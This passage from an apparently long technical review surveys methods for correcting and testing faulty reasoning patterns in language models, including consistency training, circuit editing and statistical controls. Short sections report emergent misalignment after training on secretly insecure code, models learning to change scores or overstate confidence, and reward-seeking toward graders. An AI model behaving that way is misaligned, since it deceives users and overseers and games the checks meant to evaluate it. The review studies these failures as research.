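They could also make the model reject claims too often. Suppose the model doesn't know which answer is right. Its average reward is (1 − γ₁)/2 if it always follows the claim and (1 + γ₁ − γ₂)/2 if it always rejects it. These are equal only if γ₂ is twice γ₁. With a smaller γ₂, rejecting claims gives a higher average reward on questions that the model can't answer.

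The trained model showed no such tendency with claims about what most people choose, but it may have shown a mild one with irrelevant distracting text, which it had not seen in training. It scored 85.0 percent when the distracting text favoured the wrong answer and 77.5 percent when the text favoured the right one.

The training carried over unevenly to other cues. The share of answers unaffected by misleading distractions rose from 40.6 to 79.7 percent, but for false appeals to authority it rose only from 68.5 to 72.9 percent. The model became no better at ignoring the order of the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same limitation after consistency training. Both models may therefore have learned to discount text that promotes an answer, which doesn't help when the misleading feature isn't text.

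After Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on written examples of independent reasoning, 89 percent of 50 sampled responses contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12 percent brought in relevant knowledge of the subject. After Epistemic Independence Training, 72 percent contained such phrases and 87 percent brought in relevant knowledge. The fine-tuned model still scored 80.5 percent against wrong claims about popular opinion, close to the 83.3 percent from reinforcement learning. It had therefore improved on the cue it was trained on, mostly without showing the reasoning its examples were meant to teach.

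Balanced examples suit a cue that carries no information, but a city's fame is some evidence that it is the capital. A model trained on examples where the famous city is the capital only half the time might learn to ignore that evidence. It would be better to train the model to give more weight to stronger evidence, such as the location of the parliament, and to rely on fame only when it has nothing better.

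### Teaching a way of checking

A model could also learn a procedure that catches its errors, whatever produced them. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) taught models to look for evidence against their own guesses. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three increasing numbers, and had them propose other triples to discover it. Someone who suspects "even numbers" may test 8, 10, 12, which fits. Testing 1, 2, 3 would be more useful, because it also fits and so shows that the guess is wrong.

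The researchers gave 11 models versions of this task with various rules, and all of them favoured tests that agreed with their current guess. Telling models to propose a triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect raised success rates. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved 36 percent of the tasks with this instruction and 21 percent without it.

To make this habit permanent, the researchers recorded the model's responses under the instruction, then fine-tuned the same model to give those responses without the instruction. They trained only on turns in which the model chose a triple to test, including turns from games it lost, so the model learned how to search and not which rules to guess. On new rules, the trained model did about as well as the original model with the instruction.

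The habit also carried over to the Blicket task, in which a model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. Both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B improved after training on number rules alone, though less than with an instruction written for the new task.

In another test, models that answered a difficult mathematics problem incorrectly were told so and could try up to five more times. The trained 8B model solved 60 percent of one set, compared with 33 percent for the original. The trained 32B model solved 80 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

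These are some of the best examples of a procedure carrying over to a different subject. However, the researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on the same number of their own ordinary responses, so some of the improvement may have come from further training in general. Looking for counterexamples is not always the best strategy either, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, testing an example that fits the guess can refute it.

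In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) taught models procedures that psychologists developed to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong and replaces it with a judgement based on evidence. Examples about gender alone also reduced measured bias on other subjects, by up to 14.8 percent.

But fine-tuning alone had only a modest and inconsistent effect on bias. Bias fell most when the model wrote an answer and then used one of the procedures to revise it, which suggests that the stereotype often still shaped the first draft. Raj and colleagues also caution that lower bias scores can't show whether a model handles social information differently or has become better at producing answers that do well on the tests.

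### Rewarding the steps

Rewarding a model for its final answer can reinforce a faulty rule whenever the rule happens to give the right result. For example, a model that concludes a patient has no aneurysm because a scan shows no bleeding will often be correct, since most patients have no aneurysm. Rewarding each valid step would penalise that inference even when the conclusion is correct, and so address the reasoning pattern more directly.

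This works only if the person or program assigning the rewards can recognise the bad step. Chua and colleagues judged that 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses to one set of questions were biased by a cue but coherent, meaning that the reasoning supported the wrong answer without obvious contradiction. An evaluator who didn't know the subject might well reward such a response. Consistency training reduced the figure to 15.1 percent and didn't require anyone to judge the steps. Even when Jaiswal and colleagues gave models feedback on the first wrong step, errors of physical principle were the hardest to remove.

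### When narrow training spreads too far

Corrections often spread too little, but fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's behaviour far beyond that subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the model's answers were then malicious, and some called for AI to enslave humanity.

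In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code had the same kinds of flaw, but the model did not become malicious. The difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the character giving the answers, since writing flawed code for a teacher is helpful but secretly giving it to a trusting user is not.

Later work supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found internal features associated with malicious characters, one of which strongly controlled the effect. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but the training had to include a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favoured the general change,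 which fitted the examples better and was more stable.

A correction about Canberra doesn't spread in the same way. One reason is that it is a single example, while the other training used thousands of examples that share a hidden intention to harm. Another is that the model has already learned from its training text what malicious characters are like, so a change to one existing feature can explain all of those examples at once. Giving the right answer about Canberra requires no change of character. The correction also fits many explanations, including that the model had memorised one wrong fact.

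Reinforcement learning can spread unwanted patterns too. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in an answer or changing a score they could access. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove, and a model's normal performance sometimes improved as it used its shortcut more often.

### What decides how far a change spreads

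Variety in the training examples seems to matter a lot. Chua and colleagues wrote their suggested answers in 64 different wordings. When they used only one, the average reduction for other cues fell from 37 to 20 percent. A model that always sees the same sentence can learn to ignore just that sentence, while training on many wordings favors learning what they have in common. The linear calculation for capitals gives the same result when the corrections share a habit but little else.

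Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

Variety in the training problems could create one such pressure, because it can favour strategies that work across many settings. Suppose a model practises on 1,000 problems of a single type. A trick that works only for that type can earn reward 1,000 times, as often as a general method can. If the model instead practises on ten problems from each of 100 types, a trick for one type can earn reward only ten times, while the general method can still earn it 1,000 times. Training can then favour the general method even if the model rarely used it at first.

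The general method may not be the one the developer wanted. If the same grader scores every problem, working out what it rewards is also a strategy that works everywhere. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and points out that it can produce good behaviour for the wrong reason. For example, a model might avoid cheating on a programming task only because it expects the grader to notice. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate given enough variety, even if it is very rare at the start.

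It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in training sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

Suppose a developer trains a model on hundreds of corrected capitals. If one grader scores every example using a list of capitals that contains errors, the model can learn those errors. The developer should therefore vary how answers are scored, as well as the countries and wordings.

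## Can the faulty mechanism be located in the network and repaired?

The faulty mechanism can be partly located and repaired, at least in small models. Researchers have found small sets of weights whose removal or retraining corrects most errors of a chosen type. But the repair often works less well when the same problems are worded differently, and the evidence that these weights caused the errors is incomplete.

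Three methods from 2026 approach the repair differently. REdit separates the circuits for different reasoning patterns before making a correction. DMLE edits different forms of a rule in different layers. RESCUE searches for parts of the network that it can switch off to stop the errors.

### Separating circuits before an edit

Lei and colleagues developed REdit for the logic problems on which edits made with ordinary methods had carried over so little. They first examined why editing one reasoning pattern disturbs another. They treated each attention head and feed-forward block as a node in a graph, with edges that carry one node's output to later nodes. The circuit for a pattern is the set of edges that matter most to it.

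Activation patching could measure every edge, but it would need a separate run of the model for each one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) puts the cost at two runs to compute outputs and one to compute gradients. Lei and colleagues compared each logic problem with an altered version that has the same premises but asks only about the first statement in them, so that it mainly tests recall. The estimated effect of an edge e is

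EAP(e) = ∇s · (v′ₑ − vₑ)

where vₑ is what the edge carries in the original problem, v′ₑ is what it carries in the altered one, and ∇s shows how the log-probability of the right answer responds to changes in vₑ. Suppose an edge carries a single number that falls from 2 to 1, and the gradient is 0.3. The estimate is then −0.3, meaning that swapping in the altered value would lower the log-probability by about 0.3. The researchers averaged these estimates over ten examples of a pattern, reversed the sign so that helpful edges have positive weights, and kept the top 5 percent.

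They then measured how far apart two circuits are. If w₁(e) and w₂(e) are the weights of an edge in the two circuits,

d = 1 − Σ min(w₁(e), w₂(e)) / Σ max(w₁(e), w₂(e))

Two circuits with weights (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) on the same three edges have a distance of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Lei and colleagues edited the model on one reasoning pattern and measured how much its accuracy on another changed in either direction. The changes were larger when the two patterns' circuits were closer. The researchers call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe the interference as proportional to the circuits' overlap.

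The evidence is weaker than the name suggests. It consists of straight lines fitted to scattered points, which show a tendency but not proportionality. Two of the paper's three distance measures are algebraically the same, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The logic templates' fixed answers are also a problem. The attribution measures what makes the right answer more likely, so two circuits may overlap because both patterns end in "False", and an edit that favours "False" would then affect both.

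REdit uses the relation to prepare the model for a correction. It trains the weights so that examples of the same pattern rely on similar edges and examples of different patterns rely on different ones. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(wᵢ · wᵢ⁺) / (exp(wᵢ · wᵢ⁺) + Σⱼ exp(wᵢ · wⱼ)) ]

Here wᵢ is the vector of edge weights for a few examples of one pattern, scaled to unit length. The vector wᵢ⁺ comes from other examples of that pattern, and each wⱼ comes from a different pattern. The loss falls when wᵢ resembles wᵢ⁺ more than the wⱼ. To help the change generalize to patterns outside the training set, REdit takes five small steps on each of two such comparisons, then moves the model towards the average of the two results.

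Reorganising a network like this could easily damage it, so REdit adds two protections. One penalises any change in the model's predictions on problems it already gets right. The other limits how much the reshaping can change performance on the logic problems it uses. If g is the gradient of the model's loss on those problems, REdit replaces an update u with

u′ = u − ρ (u · g / g · g) g

Setting ρ to 1 would remove, to a first approximation, all of the update that affects the loss. The researchers set it to 0.5, which removes half. At the easiest level, leaving out either protection lowered locality by four to five points.

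After the reshaping, Lei and colleagues used ordinary LoRA to correct Qwen2.5-3B on one problem, then tested it on the others. The first three columns of figures are percentages. The last is an estimate of the transfer ratio, again based on the assumption that every edit succeeded.

| Difficulty | Same-pattern accuracy before | Same-pattern accuracy after | Locality | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
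| Level 1 | 60.7 | 74.1 | 94.3 | 0.34 |
| Level 2 | 53.2 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 0.25 |
| Level 3 | 45.1 | 55.0 | 94.4 | 0.18 |

This improves on LoRA without the reshaping, which had ratios of about 0.1, and the model also kept more of its correct answers on other patterns. An older method that encourages a network to form separate modules reached 72.2 percent at level 1, but the model lost more than a third of its correct answers on other patterns.

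However, the reshaped model was already more accurate than the original before any correction, most clearly at level 1, so part of REdit's gain came from the reshaping. Reshaping is a form of training, since it uses the right answers to many problems. A fairer ratio would use the reshaped model as its baseline, and would be lower.

The benefit extended to patterns not used in the reshaping. When the researchers reshaped the model on only 20 to 80 percent of the patterns and tested it on the rest, generality and locality both fell slightly but stayed higher than without reshaping. On date questions, REdit raised same-pattern accuracy from 41.5 to 57.6 percent. It also did better than the other methods on the harder school mathematics problems. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, its advantage over AlphaEdit at level 1 was just 1.4 points.

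### What does circuit overlap measure?

REdit treats two circuits with few edges in common as separate mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a copying task, in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the copied words and word pieces were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

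The circuits for rare and common words looked different but performed the same function. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words found different edges. Edges found with one group of words also helped with the others, and a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The tests could detect a real difference, since they did so in small models that the researchers trained to use two separate rules.

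Reshaping could therefore make two lists of edges less alike without separating the computations behind them. REdit's scores on logic problems are better evidence that it works than the greater distance between the circuits.

The size of the units used to describe a circuit also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with up to 4 billion weights. When they used attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the units, as REdit does, most of the same components recurred across examples of a task, but they weren't specific to that task. With one attribution method, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than switching off another task's circuit.

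Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Switching off a task's own neurons did about 29 points more damage, but typically only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the other examples. A broad circuit may include components that every task needs, while a narrow one may apply only to the examples used to find it. Two attribution methods also found different circuits for the same task, and these overlapped less than the circuits one method found for two different tasks.

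### Editing each form of a rule in its own layers

DMLE (distributed multi-layer editing) is designed to change every form of one rule, rather than to separate patterns. Wang and colleagues developed it for the rules they had tested as formulas, descriptions and numerical instances. They used causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore method behind ROME, to find which layers matter for each form.

In GPT-J, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for numerical instances. Two Qwen models had similar peaks. In Llama 3 8B, the peaks were in layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. The middle layers may be doing arithmetic rather than storing a second copy of the rule, because completing "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is" requires a calculation, whereas completing "The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is" requires only recall.

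DMLE makes two MEMIT-style changes. The first is a shared update to the early layers for formulas and descriptions. It chooses the weight matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W k_f − v_f‖² + Σ ‖W k_d − v_d‖²

where k_f and k_d are the keys for the formula and description prompts, and v_f and v_d are the values that produce the new rule. The second update minimises the same kind of error for numerical instances alone, in the middle layers.

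DMLE raised accuracy on numerical cases by an average of 13.9 percentage points and consistency across the three forms by 50.2 points, compared with the best existing method for each of four models. The table shows where the gains came from, with all figures in percentages.

| Edit | Qwen2 7B, numerical cases | Qwen2 7B, consistent across forms | Llama 3 8B, numerical cases | Llama 3 8B, consistent across forms |
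|---|---|---|---|---|
| One form at a time (MEMIT) | 39.9 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| All three forms, same layers | 50.6 | 82.5 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
| All three forms, different layers | 63.9 | 84.9 | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| DMLE | 64.6 | 87.6 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

In both Qwen2 and Llama, most of the gain in consistency came from teaching all three forms directly. Using different layers helped mainly with numerical cases, where the gain was 13.3 points in Qwen2 and 4.9 in Llama.

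Even that gain doesn't show that the tracing found the right layers. Two updates may interfere less just because they are in different places, and Hase and colleagues found that tracing barely predicts where an edit will work. A useful control would swap the layers, editing numerical instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. If that worked just as well, the tracing results would not explain the improvement.

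GPT-J could still be inconsistent in how it used an edited rule. One edit replaced the law of refraction, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, with the false rule n₁ − sin θ₁ = n₂ − sin θ₂. GPT-J then correctly used the new rule to calculate that sin θ₂ was 0.2 when n₁ was 1.5, sin θ₁ was 0.5 and n₂ was 1.2. But when the researchers asked "What is the mathematical formula for the law of refraction?", its answer was garbled. Edits also affected neighbouring rules. After an edit to the geometric mean, GPT-J responded to a prompt about the arithmetic mean by starting to write about the geometric mean.

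### Switching off the rows behind an error

Unlike DMLE, which starts from a rule that someone has already written down, RESCUE starts from the model's errors and searches for weights that contribute to them. Liu and colleagues tested it on families of arithmetic problems. RESCUE searches only feed-forward blocks, where each row of a weight matrix produces one number.

To build each family, the researchers took one problem that a model had failed and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write variations with the same sequence of calculations. Gemini also corrected the model's solutions with as few changes as possible. In one, the model had taken $20 off a $200 leaf blower for a 20 percent discount. The corrected version takes off $40 and changes only the numbers that depend on it. The repair then has four stages:

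1. Search for rows to switch off. The original weights stay frozen, and each row has an adjustable score z, which starts at z₀. Training lowers the scores of rows whose removal makes the corrected solutions more likely, while trying to preserve answers the model already gets right.
2. Refine the choice with reinforcement learning. The model writes four solutions to each problem with the chosen rows switched off. Each solution earns a reward for its final answer and for its reasoning, which another model grades. Training changes only the scores, favouring choices of rows that lead to better solutions.
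3. Prune the result. RESCUE switches rows back on in groups and leaves them on if performance stays about the same.
4. Retrain the rows that are still off. They return to the network, and fine-tuning on the corrected solutions changes only their weights.

In the first stage, the score sets how far a row stays on:

m = 1 − clip(2σ((z₀ − z)/τ) − 1)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero, τ sets its steepness, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. At the start, z equals z₀ and m is 1, so nothing changes. As z falls, m approaches 0. A row can't be half off when the model runs, so RESCUE rounds m to 0 or 1 to compute answers but uses the unrounded value to compute gradients.

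The second stage matters because the first only makes a given corrected solution more likely. When a model writes its own solution, an early mistake can lead it to steps that don't appear in the corrected text. On a mixed set of mathematics errors, the full procedure followed by retraining brought Qwen3-8B to 91 percent on the GSM8K benchmark and Llama 3.1 8B to 77 percent. Without refinement and pruning, the scores were 87 and 73 percent.

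Switching off rows fixed most problems in a family, before any retraining. For Qwen3-8B, RESCUE switched off between 0.26 and 0.44 percent of the rows, and accuracy rose from almost zero to between 76 and 94 percent. Each family had 80 problems for the repair and 20 held back, but the published scores cover all 100. A score of 91 therefore means that the model solved at least 11 of the held-back problems, even if it solved all 80 of the others. By the same calculation, it solved at least 11 to 14 held-back problems in four of the five Qwen families, so the repair carried over to new names and numbers.

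### What happens when the wording changes

The repair carried over less well to new wording. Liu and colleagues had Gemini reword every problem, keeping the names, numbers and solution the same, then switched off the rows they had found using the original wording. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after switching off those rows. The last column is the gain on reworded problems divided by the gain on the originals.

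| Model and type of problem | Original wording | New wording | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misleading premise | 2 → 93 | 28 → 42 | 0.15 |
| Qwen: tracking a changing state | 1 → 91 | 17 → 25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen: average without the lowest value | 4 → 94 | 3 → 16 | 0.14 |
| Qwen: declining groups | 2 → 76 | 1 → 18 | 0.23 |
| Qwen: multiplying increments | 0 → 91 | 0 → 23 | 0.25 |
| Llama: cumulative target gap | 1 → 95 | 25 → 60 | 0.37 |
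| Llama: scale conversion | 36 → 92 | 35 → 53 | 0.32 |
| Llama: percentage risk | 6 → 95 | 26 → 92 | 0.74 |
| Llama: unit price and total cost | 31 → 95 | 42 → 94 | 0.81 |
| Llama: fees and change | 24 → 94 | 15 → 75 | 0.86 |

The mean gain on reworded problems was 15.0 percentage points for Qwen and 46.2 for Llama. These gains were 0.17 and 0.62 times the models' mean gains on the original problems.

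Two features of the experiment make these ratios imprecise. The scores for the original wording include the 80 problems used to find the rows, which probably inflates the gain in the denominator. The researchers also built the original sets around failures, so rewording alone sometimes raised accuracy, by as much as 26 points, and left fewer errors to fix. Comparing the share of remaining errors fixed in each wording corrects for this second problem and gives average ratios of about 0.19 for Qwen and 0.70 for Llama, so the correction makes little difference.

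Reworded problems are also an easier test than different problems with the same reasoning pattern, because they kept the original numbers and answers. Qwen's repair seems to have depended heavily on how the problems were phrased. Three of the Llama repairs affected something more general than the phrasing.

When Liu and colleagues reran the whole search on reworded problems, accuracy rose to between 94 and 96 percent in all four families they tried. Qwen's errors were therefore just as repairable in the new wording, but mostly by choosing different rows. If Qwen used a single faulty mechanism for both wordings, the first repair should have carried over better.

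### Did the search find the cause?

The repair depends on which rows are chosen, and not just any small set works. For two families per model, the researchers applied the same optimisation to ten random sets of the same size. Average accuracy stayed between 0 and 13.5 percent, and no random set exceeded 30 percent, while RESCUE reached 90 to 95 percent.

But the rows that fix an error may not have caused it. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) taught models new tasks by learning only which weights to switch off, without adjusting any weight values. On eleven tasks, the results were comparable to fine-tuning. RESCUE's search also learns from correct solutions, so it may build a new way to solve a template as well as remove a faulty one. The random sets don't rule this out. A stronger control would use the same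 search to teach the model an arbitrary wrong rule. If that worked equally well, repairing an error would be weak evidence of where it came from.

A good repair may not require finding the right components. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, looked for the word at which a model's solution to a mathematics problem went wrong. In one example, a solution that had reached "6 girls were absent, but" led to the right answer if the next word was "the" and to a wrong one if it was "no". They found the attention heads and neurons that favoured the better word and trained only those, which made up between 0.17 and 1.59 percent of the total.

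Across four models, accuracy on new problems from the same collection of templates rose by 4.4 to 11.4 percentage points. Training the whole network on the same words raised it by 4.2 to 12.1 points, and scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by no more than two points either way. Finding the decisive word mattered more than how much of the network was trained. When the researchers used the first word at which a right and a wrong solution differed, Gemma 2 9B gained 4.1 points, compared with 7.4 for the decisive word.

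Restricting the changes can still limit damage. On the mixed mathematics errors, ordinary LoRA made Llama much worse at GSM8K, while retraining only RESCUE's rows improved its performance. Liu and colleagues also repaired the five families one after another, and mean accuracy across them rose from 1.8 to 90.8 percent for Qwen and from 19.6 to 92.6 percent for Llama. Later repairs lowered accuracy on an earlier family by at most eight percentage points.

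These repairs had little effect on the models' general mathematical performance. After all five, Qwen's scores on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500 benchmark were unchanged, while Llama gained three points on GSM8K and lost six on MATH-500. Similarly, in a medical test, RESCUE raised Qwen's accuracy on selected errors from 3 to 78.5 percent, but Qwen's score on the public benchmark from which they came rose only from 59 to 60 percent. Many of those errors may have come from missing facts, which a repair to a reasoning pattern would not supply.

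### From small models and templates to large ones

REdit, DMLE and RESCUE have so far been used on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Some earlier work suggests that findings about circuits can carry over to larger models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used a circuit known from GPT-2 Small to find a way to correct GPT-2 Medium's errors on a different task. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found similar circuits in models with up to 12 billion weights, although larger models used more components.

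Larger models may not always be harder to analyse. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) found more concentrated circuits in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of similar size, and attributed this to a difference in attention design. Above a certain size, Qwen2.5's circuit for recalling facts narrowed to a single bottleneck. These results make it plausible that researchers could locate circuits in much larger models, but Venkatesh didn't test whether repairs to a reasoning pattern would spread further in those models.

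A circuit map can also go out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found that the components most important to a skill shift during fine-tuning, so later training guided by a map made beforehand may target the wrong components. RESCUE's sequential repairs partly avoid this problem by searching again at each stage. A developer who keeps updating a model would have to do the same.

A more serious limitation is that the models answered without the long written reasoning that current models often use. REdit's logic tests allowed none, and Liu and colleagues turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode. Some of the repaired errors might never have appeared with that mode on, and those that remain may come from decisions spread over thousands of words instead of one small set of rows.

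The templates also supply information that a developer would not normally have. REdit requires knowing which problems share a pattern before it can make their circuits more similar, and RESCUE needs about a hundred examples of the same failure. A developer with a single user report could have another model write the variations, as Liu and colleagues did. The weak results on reworded problems suggest that those variations should differ in phrasing and subject, so that the search doesn't select rows that matter for only one way of asking the question.

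## How can one check that the pattern is fixed?

A developer can check a repair by writing down what the suspected pattern predicts, then testing the repaired model and an unrepaired copy on questions that the repair didn't use. Some of these should be questions on which the old pattern led to correct answers, because training can replace one faulty pattern with another. Even then, the answers alone may not show whether the repair removed the pattern or only hid it.

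### Predictions before the repair

A useful description of a pattern is specific enough to make predictions that could be wrong. For the model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, the description might be "Asked for a capital, the model names the most famous city, even when it has better evidence." This predicts that the model will name Istanbul for Turkey, get France right, and choose the invented port of Marun even if the prompt places the parliament in Tesk.

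If the diagnosis is correct, a successful repair should change the answers about Turkey and Marun but not the one about France. Writing this prediction down before the repair stops anyone from deciding afterwards that the questions whose answers happened to improve were the important ones.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four kinds of consistency training in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They recorded each prediction before running the experiment and reported the ones that failed. For example, they expected every method to be much less effective when a cue came after the answer options instead of before them, but rate matching on Llama 3.1 8B was an exception.

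### What each group of questions can reveal

| Group | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected items | Australia's capital | The correction didn't work |
| Rewordings | The same question as a list entry | The correction depends on one wording |
| Logical consequences | Where Australia's parliament sits | The model repeats the fact without using it |
| Same pattern, same form | The capitals of Turkey and Nigeria | The model learned separate answers |
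| Same pattern, other subjects and formats | Nestlé's head office (Vevey, not Zurich), or Marun and Tesk in a story | The repair covers only one subject or format |
| Cases the habit gets right | The capitals of France and Japan | The model has overcorrected |
| Unrelated abilities | Arithmetic, summarising a text | The repair did general damage |

Tests of whether a pattern is fixed can easily leave out cases where the habit gives the right answer. According to Gupta and colleagues, the original tests of all four consistency methods used only cues that pointed to wrong answers. When the researchers added cues that pointed to right answers, the methods reduced the influence of those cues at least as much. In seven of the eight combinations of method and model, the reduction was 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as for wrong cues. The models had learned to give suggestions less weight rather than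 to judge whether they were right. This matters if the suggestions come from users who know the subject, though it may not if they are random.

Another check is to test the model on formats that weren't used in training. In training, the cue always came before the question. On Llama, the version of the training that matches internal vectors removed 82 percent of the harmful influence of cues placed before the answer options, but only 17 percent of the influence of similarly strong cues placed after them.

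A model's preference for one answer can also look like a repair. After rate matching, Gemma 2 2B answered D on 54 percent of the questions that had no cue, so it often appeared to resist cues for other letters. The correct answer should therefore vary across test questions, and the results should include accuracy as well as how often the old error appears.

Checking that the pattern is fixed requires measuring the model's accuracy as well as how often the pattern appears. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow planted hints to wrong answers, then tried several ways to remove the habit. On questions the model got right without a hint, gradient ascent, which trains a model away from its bad answers, reduced the share of answers that switched to the planted one from 71.9 to 0.6 percent. But the model then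 answered only 0.7 percent of all hinted questions correctly. Fine-tuning on correct solutions left the switching rate higher, at 3.9 percent, but raised accuracy on hinted questions to 45.6 percent.

### Why errors improve without a repair

Suppose a developer asks the model for the capitals of many countries, states and provinces, and collects 200 wrong answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some of these errors are due to chance. Say 120 come from capitals that the model always gets wrong, and the other 80 come from 160 capitals that it gets wrong half the time. If the developer asks the same 200 questions again, the model will get about 40 right, so accuracy rises from 0 to 20 percent although nobody has changed the model.

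Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of patients who seek treatment when their symptoms are worst and therefore tend to improve even if the treatment does nothing. Medical trials include a placebo group to measure that improvement.

One control is an untreated copy of the model, which answers the same questions again. The developer measures each gain from the copy's score instead of from zero. A second control, a copy trained for as long as the corrected model but on its own ordinary answers, would show how much of the gain comes from further training of any kind.

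Without a control, the transfer ratio can be badly wrong. Suppose the developer randomly splits the 200 errors into 100 to correct and 100 to hold back. A remedy that did nothing would appear to raise accuracy in both groups from 0 to 20 percent, which gives a perfect transfer ratio of 1.

Testing on new questions also reduces the effect of bad luck. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) selected types of problem that Claude Sonnet 5 had mostly failed in a trial, then generated new problems of each type for the actual test. This removes the effect of bad luck on individual problems, although a type could still have been selected because of bad luck on its three trial problems.

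Testing only on old errors can also miss new ones. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the new version was reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. Among the questions in the main analysis that the old version had rarely answered correctly, the new version was reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none, so a test limited to those questions would have missed every reliable decline.

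### Two remedies with the same score

The following results are invented. Remedy A writes the 100 corrected capitals into the weights one fact at a time. Remedy B fine-tunes the model on the same capitals along with varied examples that give evidence of where the government sits. Each group has 100 questions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Group | Untreated copy | Remedy A | Remedy B |
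|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected capitals | 20 | 96 | 96 |
| Rewordings | 21 | 90 | 93 |
| Logical consequences | 30 | 52 | 78 |
| Held-out capitals, same pattern | 20 | 28 | 77 |
| Same pattern, other subjects and formats | 20 | 22 | 58 |
| Capitals the habit gets right | 95 | 94 | 83 |
| Unrelated abilities | 70 | 70 | 69 |

Both remedies gain 76 points on the corrected capitals. On held-out capitals, A gains 8 points and B gains 57, so their transfer ratios are 8/76 = 0.11 and 57/76 = 0.75. For other subjects and formats, the ratios are 0.03 for A and 0.50 for B. If the developer had measured gains from zero instead of from the untreated copy's score, A's ratio for held-out capitals would have been 28/96 = 0.29, almost three times the correct value.

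B has changed much more of the pattern, but it has also overcorrected. It now gets 17 of the 100 capitals wrong where the habit would have been right, compared with 5 for the untreated copy. Which remedy is better depends on what users ask. If the habit fails on a share s of their questions about capitals, the two remedies are equally accurate when

94(1 − s) + 28s = 83(1 − s) + 77s

This gives s = 11/60, or about 18 percent. B is better if the habit fails more often than that, and A is better if it fails less often.

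How much of this could be chance? For a score p on n independent questions, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A's score of 28 percent on held-out capitals has a margin of error of 8.8 points with 100 questions and 4.4 points with 400. The margin for a difference between two scores is wider. If the two models had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the margin on A's 8-point gain would be 11.8 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. With 400 questions each, the margin would be 5.9 points.

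A paired test gets more information from the same number of questions. Both models answer the same ones, and only the questions on which they differ count towards the gain. Suppose A gets 10 capitals right that the untreated copy gets wrong, and the reverse happens for 2. With b = 10, c = 2 and n = 100, the standard error, a measure of the typical error due to chance, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(12 − 0.64) / 100 = 3.4 percentage points

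The margin is then 6.6 points, so the gain of 8 is probably real. An exact test supports this, since a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4 percent of the time if each of the 12 differences were equally likely to go either way. A's transfer ratio is still uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.19.

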